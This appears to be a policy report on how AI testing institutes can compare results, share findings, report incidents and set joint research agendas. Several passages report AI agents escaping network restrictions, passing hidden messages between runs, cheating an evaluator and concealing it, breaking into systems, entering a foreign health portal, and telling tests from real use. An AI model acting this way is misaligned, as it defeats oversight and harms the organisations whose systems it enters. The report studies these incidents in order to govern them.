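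When a result looks wrong, the pilot institute invites the institute that submitted it to check for numerical errors, but doesn't reveal the size or direction of the anomaly. If the check finds no error, the result stands. In the 2024 AI pilot, by contrast, the three teams saw one another's scores and then debugged together. That helped them learn, but it was a weak test of whether institutes agree, since people tend to stop looking for bugs once the numbers match. Institutes could both test agreement and learn from one another by submitting their scores blind, publishing them, and only then sharing their code.

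### When a difference counts as a disagreement

To compare two results, metrologists divide the gap between them by their combined uncertainty:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and each U is an expanded uncertainty, meaning two standard errors. A value of E above 1 indicates disagreement. If two institutes are measuring the same thing and have stated their uncertainties correctly, E will exceed 1 only about 5% of the time.

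Suppose one institute scores a model at 62% and another at 71%, each on its own random sample of 200 items. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* items is √(p(1 − p)/n), and doubling it gives expanded uncertainties of about 6.9 and 6.4 percentage points. Combined, these come to 9.4 points, so E is 9/9.4, or about 0.96, and the institutes don't count as disagreeing. If each had used 800 items and got the same scores, the uncertainties would be half as large and E would be about 1.9, a clear disagreement.

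A value of E below 1 is weak evidence of agreement when the samples are small. With 200 items per institute, the comparison would miss a true gap of nine points about half the time. An institute can also lower E by claiming a larger uncertainty than it has, so institutes need to publish their uncertainties with their results. Ten institutes form 45 pairs, and E would exceed 1 by chance for about two of them even if all ten institutes agreed perfectly.

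Comparing every institute with a single reference value requires fewer comparisons, but an outlier can distort that value. If a third institute scores 70%, and each of the three uses 800 independent items, the weighted average is 67.9%. The institute at 71% is 3.1 points above this average, which is more than the expanded uncertainty of 2.6 points, so it counts as disagreeing with the reference value. This happens even though it is only one point above the third institute, because the low score has pulled the average down. Metrologists therefore check whether the results are consistent before averaging them, and may leave out an outlier or use the median, which here would be 70%.

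The formula also assumes that the two samples are independent. Institutes that run a common benchmark use the same items, and they need a paired analysis, which compares the results item by item. Suppose both run the same 200 items and again get 62% and 71%. They agree on 174 items. On 22 items only the second institute records a success, and on 4 only the first does. The standard error of the difference is

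√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

where *b* and *c* are the two kinds of mismatch, 22 and 4. This gives about 2.5 points. The gap of nine points is now 1.8 times its expanded uncertainty, so the institutes clearly disagree, and the independent formula would have missed it. Items that are hard for one institute's set-up are usually hard for the other's, and the paired analysis removes this shared difficulty from the noise. If the institutes had disagreed on 90 items, split 54 to 36, the ratio would be back at about 0.96.

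Institutes have to exchange their results for every item, because they can't tell from the percentages alone which of these cases applies. In the agent exercise, one model passed 57.1% of the tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. Treating the two sets of 156 tasks as independent gives an E of about 0.86, which suggests no clear difference. But the Farsi tasks were translations of the English ones, so a paired analysis might well show a clear difference.

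The formula also works, roughly, for the 2024 pilot. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes printed a "±" value after each British and American score without defining it. For GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, the values match one standard error. If that is what they are, E for the final British and American scores of 94.8% and 96.4% is about 1.0. Even after the repairs, then, the two scores were on the borderline between agreement and disagreement, and a paired analysis could show a definite disagreement. For SQuAD 2.0, where the prompts differed, E is about 9.

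### How far the comparison with weights holds

Singapore's score for an unchanged AI model moved by more than six percentage points when the teams fixed their software. A metal weight, by contrast, hardly changes while it travels between laboratories. The old international kilogram and its official copies drifted apart by about 50 micrograms in a century, or 50 parts in a billion, and metrologists considered that serious enough to help justify a new definition in 2019.

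Between one institute's test and the next, a developer can also update or withdraw a model that it hosts. Open-weight models avoid this problem, because every institute can confirm that it has exactly the same file. Even with the same file, details such as cloud hosting, hardware and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save memory) can alter a result, according to the pilot. An open model is still the best available shared reference for comparing institutes' results, and it lets institutes check their own procedures before they test anything secret.

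Institutes may get different results because some are better at prompting a model. If nine institutes fail to get a model to break into a network and a tenth succeeds, the tenth may just be better at elicitation, whereas a laboratory that disagrees slightly with nine others about an object's weight has probably made a mistake. A reference value based on the institutes' average would then understate what the model can do. Institutes therefore need two kinds of comparison. In the first, everyone uses identical prompts and settings, so any difference beyond chance points to a fault in somebody's procedure. In the second, each institute gets the same number of staff hours to reach the highest score it can, and confirms that score on fresh items. The highest confirmed score is the most useful reference value, and the gap between it and another institute's score measures how much capability that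 institute missed.

Contamination, where test items leak into a model's training data, makes tests less reliable over time. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST testing programme that guards against this by keeping its datasets hidden. The programme scores every model with the same metrics, so models can be compared with each other. But because one organisation runs all the tests, the programme can't show whether another institute would get the same scores. A network of institutes could check this, while still guarding against contamination, by releasing a new batch of hidden items to all its members on the same day.

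Agreement could also become harder to reach as systems grow more complicated. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, said that moving from models to systems to groups of agents introduces many more sources of variance, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). In the same article, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Institutes could therefore agree exactly on a score that predicts nothing about how a model behaves in a hospital, for example. Measurements of mass don't have this weakness, because an object has the same mass in a laboratory and in a shop.

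Finally, institutes may not have the same access to a model. One that can switch off the model's safeguards and another that uses the public version are testing different things, so a large E between them would not reflect the quality of their work. For a comparison on a closed frontier model, the developer would have to give at least two institutes the same version with the same permissions, and keep it unchanged until they had all finished.

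## Sharing results, sensitive findings and incident reports

Even when two institutes get the same result from the same model, this saves work only if their governments accept each other's tests. Chemical regulators agreed to do so in 1981, and their system shows how much preparation this takes. Sharing is harder for AI because some findings would help attackers, and because a government may need to know within hours if an AI agent has broken into one of its systems.

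### How chemical regulators accept one another's tests

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide around the world must convince each government that it is safe, and the tests cost about €21.5 million per pesticide. To spare companies from repeating them, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* in 1981. It requires each member to accept safety data from another member country if the laboratory followed common test guidelines and the principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The OECD explains that this requirement is legally binding, whereas using the guidelines in a country's own testing is only recommended.

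A government must accept the data but may interpret them as it likes. One country can ban a pesticide and another can approve it after looking at the same study on rats. An AI agreement could work the same way. If a model broke into a network in 12 of 40 runs of a British test, Japan would accept the figure and decide for itself whether Japanese hospitals may use the model.

The test guidelines contain over 160 methods, each testing a particular property, such as whether a substance irritates skin. Good Laboratory Practice covers how a laboratory organises and records its work. A study director signs a plan before the experiments begin, and the laboratory records whether any later departure from the plan was intended. The laboratory also keeps the raw data, and staff who don't work on the study check the study's quality. American regulators had introduced similar rules in 1978, after discovering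 that Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory, had faked safety studies.

Inspection came later, with the OECD's *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques* (1989), which requires each country to inspect the laboratories on its territory that carry out such tests and to audit individual studies. Auditors compare the raw data with the report and check that the laboratory followed its plan. They must not have a financial interest in the laboratory or in the companies that pay for its studies. A government with doubts about a foreign study can ask the inspectors in that country about it.

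Acceptance depends on all three parts. Without common methods, two honest laboratories may measure different things. Without Good Laboratory Practice, a foreign regulator can't tell whether a laboratory discarded runs it disliked, and without inspection, the regulator has only the laboratory's word that it followed the rules. The OECD therefore limits the obligation to accept data to data from countries whose inspection programmes it has evaluated, and these don't include all its own members.

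Non-members have been able to join since 1997. A newcomer first accepts everyone else's data, while the others may still refuse its data. Meanwhile, it can attend training courses and observe evaluations in other countries. Three experts then visit to assess its inspection programme, and if they and the OECD are satisfied, the others must accept its data too. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have completed the process. An AI roadmap could offer a similar route to countries outside the Network.

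The OECD's environment, health and safety programme saves around €309 million a year, after about €8 million in costs, according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. The OECD's *Testing of chemicals* credits the whole saving to mutual acceptance, though only nearly all of it comes from avoiding repeat tests. Pesticides account for about two-thirds. The OECD counted 11 new pesticides a year, each sold in an average of 3.5 regions. It assumed, based on a survey of manufacturers, that without common methods each further region would reject 35% of the data. The yearly saving on pesticides is therefore 11 × €21.5 million × 35% × 2.5 further regions, or about €207 million.

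If regions rejected only 20%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. The OECD considers its assumption conservative because countries are unlikely to accept so much data based on unfamiliar methods. Nobody can check the assumption, since the system has existed for over 40 years, but even the lower saving is many times the cost of the programme.

### Which of these parts exist for AI

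The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has started work on common methods, but its guidance covers how to run automated tests in general. A chemical testing guideline describes one test in enough detail for a laboratory to carry it out. The equivalent for AI would be named tests, each with its own tasks, tools and scoring rule, and governments don't appear to have agreed on any.

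AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, is the nearest thing to Good Laboratory Practice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes its minimum conditions. Evaluators must be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and enough time to be thorough. They decide what to test, how to test it and how to present the results, and they must be open about their methods.

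These conditions address AI evaluators' dependence on developers, whose servers they usually have to use to reach the model. Chemists rarely have this problem, because a laboratory that has a pesticide sample can test it whenever it likes. AEF-1 therefore mainly protects the evaluator from the developer. It does less to protect governments from a careless or dishonest evaluator, which is the purpose of Good Laboratory Practice. A roadmap would need both kinds of protection, which it might provide by adding rules on study plans, raw data and internal checks to AEF-1.

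Inspection has barely begun. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the first American steps. Under a law California passed in September 2026, a state agency will approve organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would have the Department of Commerce license evaluators and require an assessment every six months. If Congress passed it, other governments would at least have a single American authority to deal with.

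Mutual acceptance would also prevent less duplicate testing for AI than it does for chemicals. It saves chemical companies money because many governments demand safety data before a product goes on sale. Few governments demand comparable data on AI models, so a developer gains little when a second country accepts its test results. This is a good reason to put mutual acceptance late in a roadmap, after common tests and inspections. The OECD took eight years to go from its first decision to binding rules on inspection.

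Kalkar and colleagues would object to "tested once, accepted everywhere". They argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to another country, group of users or version of the system, because the risk depends on how people use it. The OECD's distinction between data and interpretation answers much of this objection, since each government would still judge the risk in its own country. It doesn't solve the problem of new versions, because a developer may update a model a week after it is tested, while a pesticide stays the same molecule. Acceptance should therefore apply to one exact version and lapse when the developer changes it.

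### The genome scientists' 24-hour rule

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda to agree on how to share data. Laboratories would automatically release stretches of sequence longer than about 1,000 DNA letters, preferably within 24 hours, rather than wait for a journal article. Anyone could use the data for free. These rules became known as the Bermuda Principles.

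The scientists wanted daily release partly because laboratories in different countries had divided up the genome, and it showed each of them what the others had finished. It also let people looking for disease genes use incomplete data straight away. Many of the project's leaders also wanted the sequence in the public domain before companies could patent it. John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, who promoted the rule, had already shared data freely while sequencing the genome of a tiny worm.

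The main funders, including America's National Institutes of Health and Britain's Wellcome Trust, made rapid release a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that withheld its data put its next grant at risk. Compliance was easy to check because the sequences went into public databases. Governments could put a similar condition in their contracts with outside evaluators, but they would have less influence over a developer that pays for its own tests.

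The rule ran into problems fairly soon. Funders in some countries, including Germany, had wanted to give industrial partners a head start. Celera, a company founded in 1998 to sequence the genome privately, could download the public data every day and combine them with its own, which it didn't release on the same terms. Scientists who generated data also worried that others would analyse them and publish the results first. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, funders and scientists reaffirmed rapid release but asked users to let the scientists who produced the data publish the first overall analysis.

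Privacy was a harder problem. In 2008 researchers showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could sometimes use a genetic study's summary statistics to tell whether that person had taken part. The National Institutes of Health promptly took such statistics off its open website and required people to apply for them, so a field that had made openness a principle ended up with tiers of access.

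AI evaluators would probably find 24 hours too short, because they may discover a software fault only when they compare their work with other teams', as happened in the Network's 2024 pilot. They could still commit to a fixed deadline, such as 30 days after testing ends, and would have to explain why if they missed it.

### What evaluators should keep back

Some AI test results are more dangerous to share than most DNA sequences. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain detailed questions about making one, along with the correct answers. A report on how testers got past a model's safeguards also shows others how to do it.

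The Canadian AI Safety Institute suggests that evaluators be as transparent as they can by default, then use "selective disclosure", which means deciding deliberately what to withhold. It says they should at least explain the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute summarised this as a case for maximum transparency, although the Canadian institute would still withhold dangerous datasets, insights from attacks on safeguards, and test items that developers might train on.

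When evaluators can't publish a dataset, the Canadian institute wants them to explain how they made and validated it, and perhaps to give invented examples. They could share attack methods securely with the developer or government institutes. Evaluators should also consider what people could infer from the details they publish. Even without instructions, headline scores can help an attacker. For example, a ranking of five models by how easily users can get past their safeguards suggests which model to try first. A sensible evaluator would give the weakest model's developer a few weeks to fix it before publishing the ranking.

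Selective disclosure can be misused because somebody has to decide what counts as sensitive, and embarrassing findings are easy to describe as dangerous. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers can impose reporting constraints on evaluators they invite in, and that disputes over publication have arisen since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in their companies. A roadmap could give developers a fixed period, such as ten working days, to request the removal of specific details, but no say over the conclusions. Evaluators who withheld anything would have to say so, give the general reason, and name who holds the full version.

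### Tiers of sharing

The Canadian institute distinguishes three audiences: the public, developers, and trusted bodies such as governments and networks of evaluators. An intergovernmental roadmap benefits from treating institutes and governments as separate audiences, because the institutes' testers need technical detail while ministers mostly need warnings.

| Tier | What it contains | Conditions |
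|---|---|---|
| Public | Purpose, model version and settings, method, scores with uncertainty, limits, conflicts of interest, and a note of anything withheld | None |
| Between institutes | The result of every run, transcripts, secret test items, ways past safeguards | Named staff, secure storage, no passing on without the sender's consent |
| Between governments | Findings that affect national security, urgent warnings | Named contact points and agreed deadlines |

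Everything should start in the public tier, where the Paris Declaration's planned repository would fit. An evaluator that wants to restrict an item should give a reason and a date for reconsidering the restriction. Similarly, computer security researchers who find a flaw tell the software company privately and often publish after 90 days, so the company can't postpone a repair forever. Security teams also label messages with one of four colours to show how far the recipient may pass them on. Institutes could adopt both practices with very little negotiation.

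The middle tier will be the hardest to build. A developer may show one institute how to get past a model's safeguards but refuse if nine others will receive the same file, and a single leak could end the arrangement. Two governments that are already partners, such as Britain and Canada, could try it before the whole Network does. Countries with no institute would start with only the public tier, although they depend most on tests run by others. They could earn access to the other tiers as non-members do in the OECD system, by showing inspectors that they can protect what they receive.

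### Incident reports

An evaluator can choose when to publish a test result, but after an incident, the organisation that needs the information often doesn't know that anything has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 72 to 101 days later, depending on the day in June it happened.

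Useful evidence can disappear in ten weeks. An agency that doesn't know about an intrusion can't save the logs that would show what the intruder saw. It can't close the opening or warn patients if they need warning. Testing institutes in other countries also can't check whether the same agent behaves the same way towards their own portals.

Existing rules have quite different deadlines:

| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline |
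|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | A government tells the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency | 24 hours after assessing the event |
| EU data protection law | An organisation responsible for personal data tells its regulator about a breach | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A developer tells the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, depending on the harm |
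| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | A developer tells the state's emergency office, or another suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

None of these rules would have obliged OpenAI to tell the Australian government. The two AI rules require reports to authorities in Brussels and Sacramento. Data protection law puts the duty on the organisation responsible for the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Roadmap drafters could close this gap by requiring the developer to tell the affected organisation directly, as soon as the developer knows whose system the agent entered. The developer would also tell its own government, which would pass the report to a contact point in the affected country and to the other signatories. The organisation would hear sooner from the developer than through governments,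 but the government reports would let signatories notice when the same thing has happened in several countries.

Every deadline in the table starts when somebody discovers or assesses the incident. A developer that rarely examines its agents' logs could therefore report an incident months after it happened without missing a deadline. If a roadmap also required developers to review those logs within 14 days and report an incident within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would have heard by 17 July at the latest, 55 days earlier than it did.

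Drafters also have to define an incident. The International Health Regulations avoid a long definition by having governments answer four questions about an outbreak: whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A government must report if the answer to any two is yes. An AI version might use these four:

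- Did an AI system do something its operator had not authorised?
- Did it enter a computer system without the owner's permission?
- Did it cause serious harm, or could it easily have done so?
- Did it affect anyone in another country?

Under the same rule of two, the Medicare case would count because the agent entered somebody else's system in another country. Nobody would first need to establish whether it had harmed a patient. If a model cheated inside a closed test, the answer would be yes only to the first question, so the developer could include the incident in the ordinary test report. The rule might also cover thousands of agents that ignore a foreign shop's terms of use. Drafters would have to exclude public web pages, try the questions on past cases and adjust them.

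In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points to the health regulations as a model because they require countries to give timely warning even while the facts are uncertain. He also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents, which lets countries understand a report without arguing about terms during the emergency. AI incidents are harder to classify because they cross categories, as when a cyber attack disables a biology laboratory's safety controls.

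Mengesha proposes a register in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies record in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. A public authority would check these plans for gaps and contradictions. Companies may resist because a written plan limits their freedom later, so he suggests rewarding good plans with benefits such as access to public computing power. Governments could begin with one scenario modelled on the Medicare case, each writing down who would call whom, on what number, and how soon. The exercise would cost almost nothing and would probably show that some governments lack a contact to call.

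Fear of the consequences also discourages reporting. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. American aviation reduces this fear by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI roadmap could offer developers similar protection from fines if they promptly report unintended incidents. It should not protect them from claims by people they have harmed, or reporting would become an easy way to escape responsibility.

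### Obstacles to sharing and possible remedies

**Trade secrets.** Developers don't want competitors to learn how their models work, and a full test record may reveal some of it. The OECD faced the same concern about chemicals. Its inspectors can see commercially valuable information, but national authorities must prevent anyone who handles it from disclosing it. Unless the authorities have removed the secrets, an inspection report goes only to regulators, the laboratory and the companies that commissioned the studies. AI institutes could use nearly the same rule. They would also need to protect testers. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise that developers will not punish good-faith research.

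**National security.** A government may classify a finding, for example because the test used secret knowledge about nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies write summaries that leave out sources and methods so that allies can act on the conclusions. Institutes could likewise share which version of the model was tested, the type of danger and the recommended precaution. A government may also want to keep a software flaw secret so that its spies can use it. A deadline for either telling the software's maker or justifying the delay to a senior official would limit such secrecy, though other countries would have little means of checking that the government complied.

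**Antitrust law.** Competition authorities may be suspicious when rival developers exchange information, particularly if the companies then all delay a product. In 2014, American authorities addressed a similar concern about cyber security by stating that properly designed exchanges of threat information were unlikely to break antitrust law. A 2015 act of Congress then explicitly exempted such exchanges. AI companies could ask for the same treatment, and meanwhile send their reports to a government institute instead of to each other. The reports should cover technical facts, such as a newly discovered way to bypass safeguards, and leave out prices and release dates. An agreement among rivals to hold back their models would carry much more legal risk, and governments would have to authorise it separately.

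**Contamination.** The Canadian institute recommends keeping some test items secret and comparing a model's scores on the secret and public items to detect whether it has trained on the published ones. It adds that evaluators must withhold a large share of the items, since developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. Withholding more items also makes the comparison more reliable. Suppose evaluators divide a 200-item test at random, and a model scores 80% on the public items and 60% on the secret ones. With 100 items in each group, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is good evidence of contamination. With only 25 secret items, the margin is about 20.5 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. Institutes can let others check their work by sharing the secret items within the Network, and can publish each set after replacing it.

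## Setting a shared research agenda

Institutes can share only what they have measured. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, for example, and no institute can reliably determine how a model would have behaved if it hadn't detected the test. If ten institutes work on that problem separately, several may spend two years on the same approach. A research agenda can prevent this by listing, in order, the problems the signatories will work on. Its drafters need to know where the evidence is thin and have a way to choose among the gaps.

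### Two reports on what researchers know

Governments already have two shared accounts of the evidence. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which leaders asked for at Bletchley in 2023 and which Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs. The British government commissioned it and AISI houses its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, supplies some of the staff. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between, as AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* describes.

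The 2025 edition also covered subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid overlap with the second body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks for one summary report a year and briefs on particular subjects when the panel thinks them necessary. The 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates and will serve until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No more than two may share a nationality, and none may work for the UN.

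| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From the governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | From the UN General Assembly, August 2025 |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | A chair and a team of over 30 writers | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers, who comment on drafts | They appoint the members but don't approve the findings |
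| Secretariat | AISI and Mila | The UN's technology office, with staff from other UN bodies |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first assessment in July, three months after its first meeting. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may come too late to help. A research agenda can ease the dilemma by prioritizing the studies likely to produce the most useful evidence.

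Both also identify gaps that an agenda could fill. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. The panel could not draw confident conclusions about how far AI makes it easier for non-state groups to cause a pandemic. It also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company pledges, and found only limited evidence on whether they work.

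The agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because a mistake in one could easily turn up in the other. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, two other panel members were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report when it explains the evidence dilemma.

### How independent the two bodies are

National nominees gave only technical feedback on the International AI Safety Report, and its writers had full discretion over its content. China had a nominee but the United States did not, so the American government has less of a stake in the findings. The UN panel has two American and two Chinese members, but they serve in a personal capacity, so their membership doesn't show that either government supports the panel's work.

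Critics questioned the panel's independence within a week of its first report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and that it published no declarations of members' interests. They were also unsure whether governments could filter its findings. These critics were not opposed to the idea of a panel, since Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

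The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026) stated that the UN neither reviews nor approves the panel's findings and that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The General Assembly requires panel members to disclose conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures.

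Two of the criticisms matter more for a research agenda. The panel has a mandate to document disagreement among scientists, yet its report presents a broad consensus and notes only that members need not endorse every point. The report also doesn't explain why some subjects receive more attention than others. Tucker and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk reflects the interests of prominent members. That emphasis may still be right, but a government asked to fund it could fairly ask how the panel chose it.

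In climate science, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues see this as the panel's most serious independence problem, and it probably does soften some sentences. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. Neither AI report has such a step. A roadmap could add one without changing the science, for example by requiring each signatory to reply within 90 days, naming the gaps it will work on and those it won't.

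The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work quickly. It released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cyber training and evaluations got around network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

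The brief's most useful finding for a research agenda is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. Incidents are therefore a natural subject for joint research. The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems, but its mandate does not allow it to recommend any of their methods, so somebody else has to turn the evidence into a list of tasks.

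### The Singapore Consensus

The best-known attempt to list research priorities is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in Singapore on 26 April 2025 and was published on 8 May. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and people from several government institutes. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for a Singaporean government agency, but everyone contributed as an individual, so the document does not commit any government.

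It divides technical research into three areas: risk assessment, development, and control. Risk assessment covers how to measure the severity and likelihood of harm, make those measurements repeatable, and give outside auditors secure access to models. Ideally that access would be double-blind, so the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and the developer couldn't see which tests the evaluator ran. Development follows ordinary safety engineering, in which researchers specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does. Control begins after release and covers methods for monitoring systems, stepping in when they misbehave, and helping society withstand the failures that still occur.

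An eight-member committee prepared the first draft by combining the 2025 International AI Safety Report with 13 other documents, including priority lists from AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants commented in several rounds, and the committee kept the points on which they broadly agreed. This method is good at covering every important topic but bad at choosing among them, because each school of thought has a reason to keep its own topic in and nobody has to argue for leaving one out. The result would give little help to a government with money for only two projects. Song and colleagues name priorities but assign no tasks, so eighteen months later nobody can be held responsible for unfinished work.

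Song and colleagues' most valuable argument is that companies and countries competing on AI still have "areas of mutual interest", in which a developer gains by sharing its work even with a competitor. Some safety advances bring little competitive advantage, while an accident or an attack can harm everyone. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. Their examples for AI include carefully defined risk thresholds, some methods of verification, and warnings that a new system could help criminals around the world.

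The cold war offers some support. In the early 1960s American officials publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. They did so partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit similar locks, since the United States lost nothing if Soviet weapons became harder to steal.

Song and colleagues accept that the argument holds only for some research, since methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. They rely on a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, who asked whether cooperation in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. Bucknall and colleagues considered verification mechanisms and shared protocols the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. The aviation comparison is also imperfect because regulators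 can ground an aircraft, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate, while AI developers face much weaker pressure.

The document has also dated quickly. In May 2025, Song and colleagues cited a broad consensus that current AI lacked the capabilities to escape human control. Sixteen months later, the UN panel was studying a case in which agents had escaped restrictions set by their developer. The listed topics still look sensible, but loss of control would probably rank higher today.

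### From a hundred reactors to six

Nuclear engineers went much further in 2002. The United States and eight other countries had set up the Generation IV International Forum to choose designs for a new generation of reactors that could enter service by about 2030. The forum started with more than a hundred concepts.

The forum's experts agreed on the criteria before they compared designs. They set eight goals, covering sustainability, cost, safety, and protection against theft and weapons use, and broke these down into 15 criteria and 24 measures. For each criterion, they estimated a range of likely performance, using existing water-cooled reactors as the baseline. Unbuilt designs got wide ranges, so their promoters couldn't get them selected on the strength of a confident guess. The experts screened out the weaker concepts, and the member governments then picked six, considering both the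 scores and national interests.

The roadmap then divided the research on each design into three phases. In the viability phase, researchers had to show that the basic idea could work, for example that a material would survive the heat. In the performance phase, they would test components at realistic scale and improve the design. The last phase would be a demonstration with a working prototype. The more expensive phases therefore depended on results from cheaper ones, and one design could stall without delaying the other five.

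Legal agreements came later, starting with a framework agreement that five governments signed in 2005 and others joined afterwards. Under it, members made separate arrangements in 2006 for four of the six designs, each with its own steering committee. In 2010 they put the other two, the lead-cooled and molten salt reactors, under looser memoranda of understanding. Countries joined the work only on designs that interested them.

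The roadmap's dates were too optimistic. Its best-case dates for deployment were 2015 for the sodium-cooled fast reactor, 2020 for the very-high-temperature reactor, and 2025 for the other four designs. Russia did connect a large sodium-cooled reactor to its grid in December 2015, but the design dates from the 1980s, and Russia joined the forum only in 2006. China's high-temperature reactor began commercial operation in December 2023, but it heats its gas to 750°C, below the roadmap's target of 1,000°C. Nobody has built a gas-cooled fast reactor or a supercritical-water reactor. In its 2014 update, the forum postponed the end of the viability phase for two designs by about ten years.

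The Fukushima accident of 2011 and tight budgets probably explain part of the delay. The forum also had no power over national programmes. France led much of the work on sodium-cooled reactors until 2019, when it shelved its planned demonstration plant, and the forum could not prevent this. Even so, as with the G20's payments roadmap, the published dates let anyone see which designs fell behind.

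The forum's selection alone took about two years, which is far too long for an AI agenda given how fast frontier models are improving.

### A research roadmap in a few weeks

The World Health Organization (WHO) worked much faster in 2020. On 11 and 12 February, six weeks after the first reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan, it brought scientists and research funders together in Geneva. In March it published a roadmap for COVID-19 research with eight immediate actions and nine themes, including the origin of the virus, vaccines and ethics. It could move quickly because, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, it had set up a standing programme for research during epidemics. The funders already knew one another, and WHO staff had written roadmaps for other diseases.

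The roadmap guided some important work. Within days of its publication, the WHO announced Solidarity, a trial in which hospitals around the world tested the same drugs under one simple protocol. By October 2020 it had enrolled 11,330 patients in 30 countries, enough to show that the first four treatments it tested, including hydroxychloroquine, did little or nothing to prevent deaths in hospital. Funders also sorted their projects under the roadmap's headings in a public database, and this helped them see which themes had too little research.

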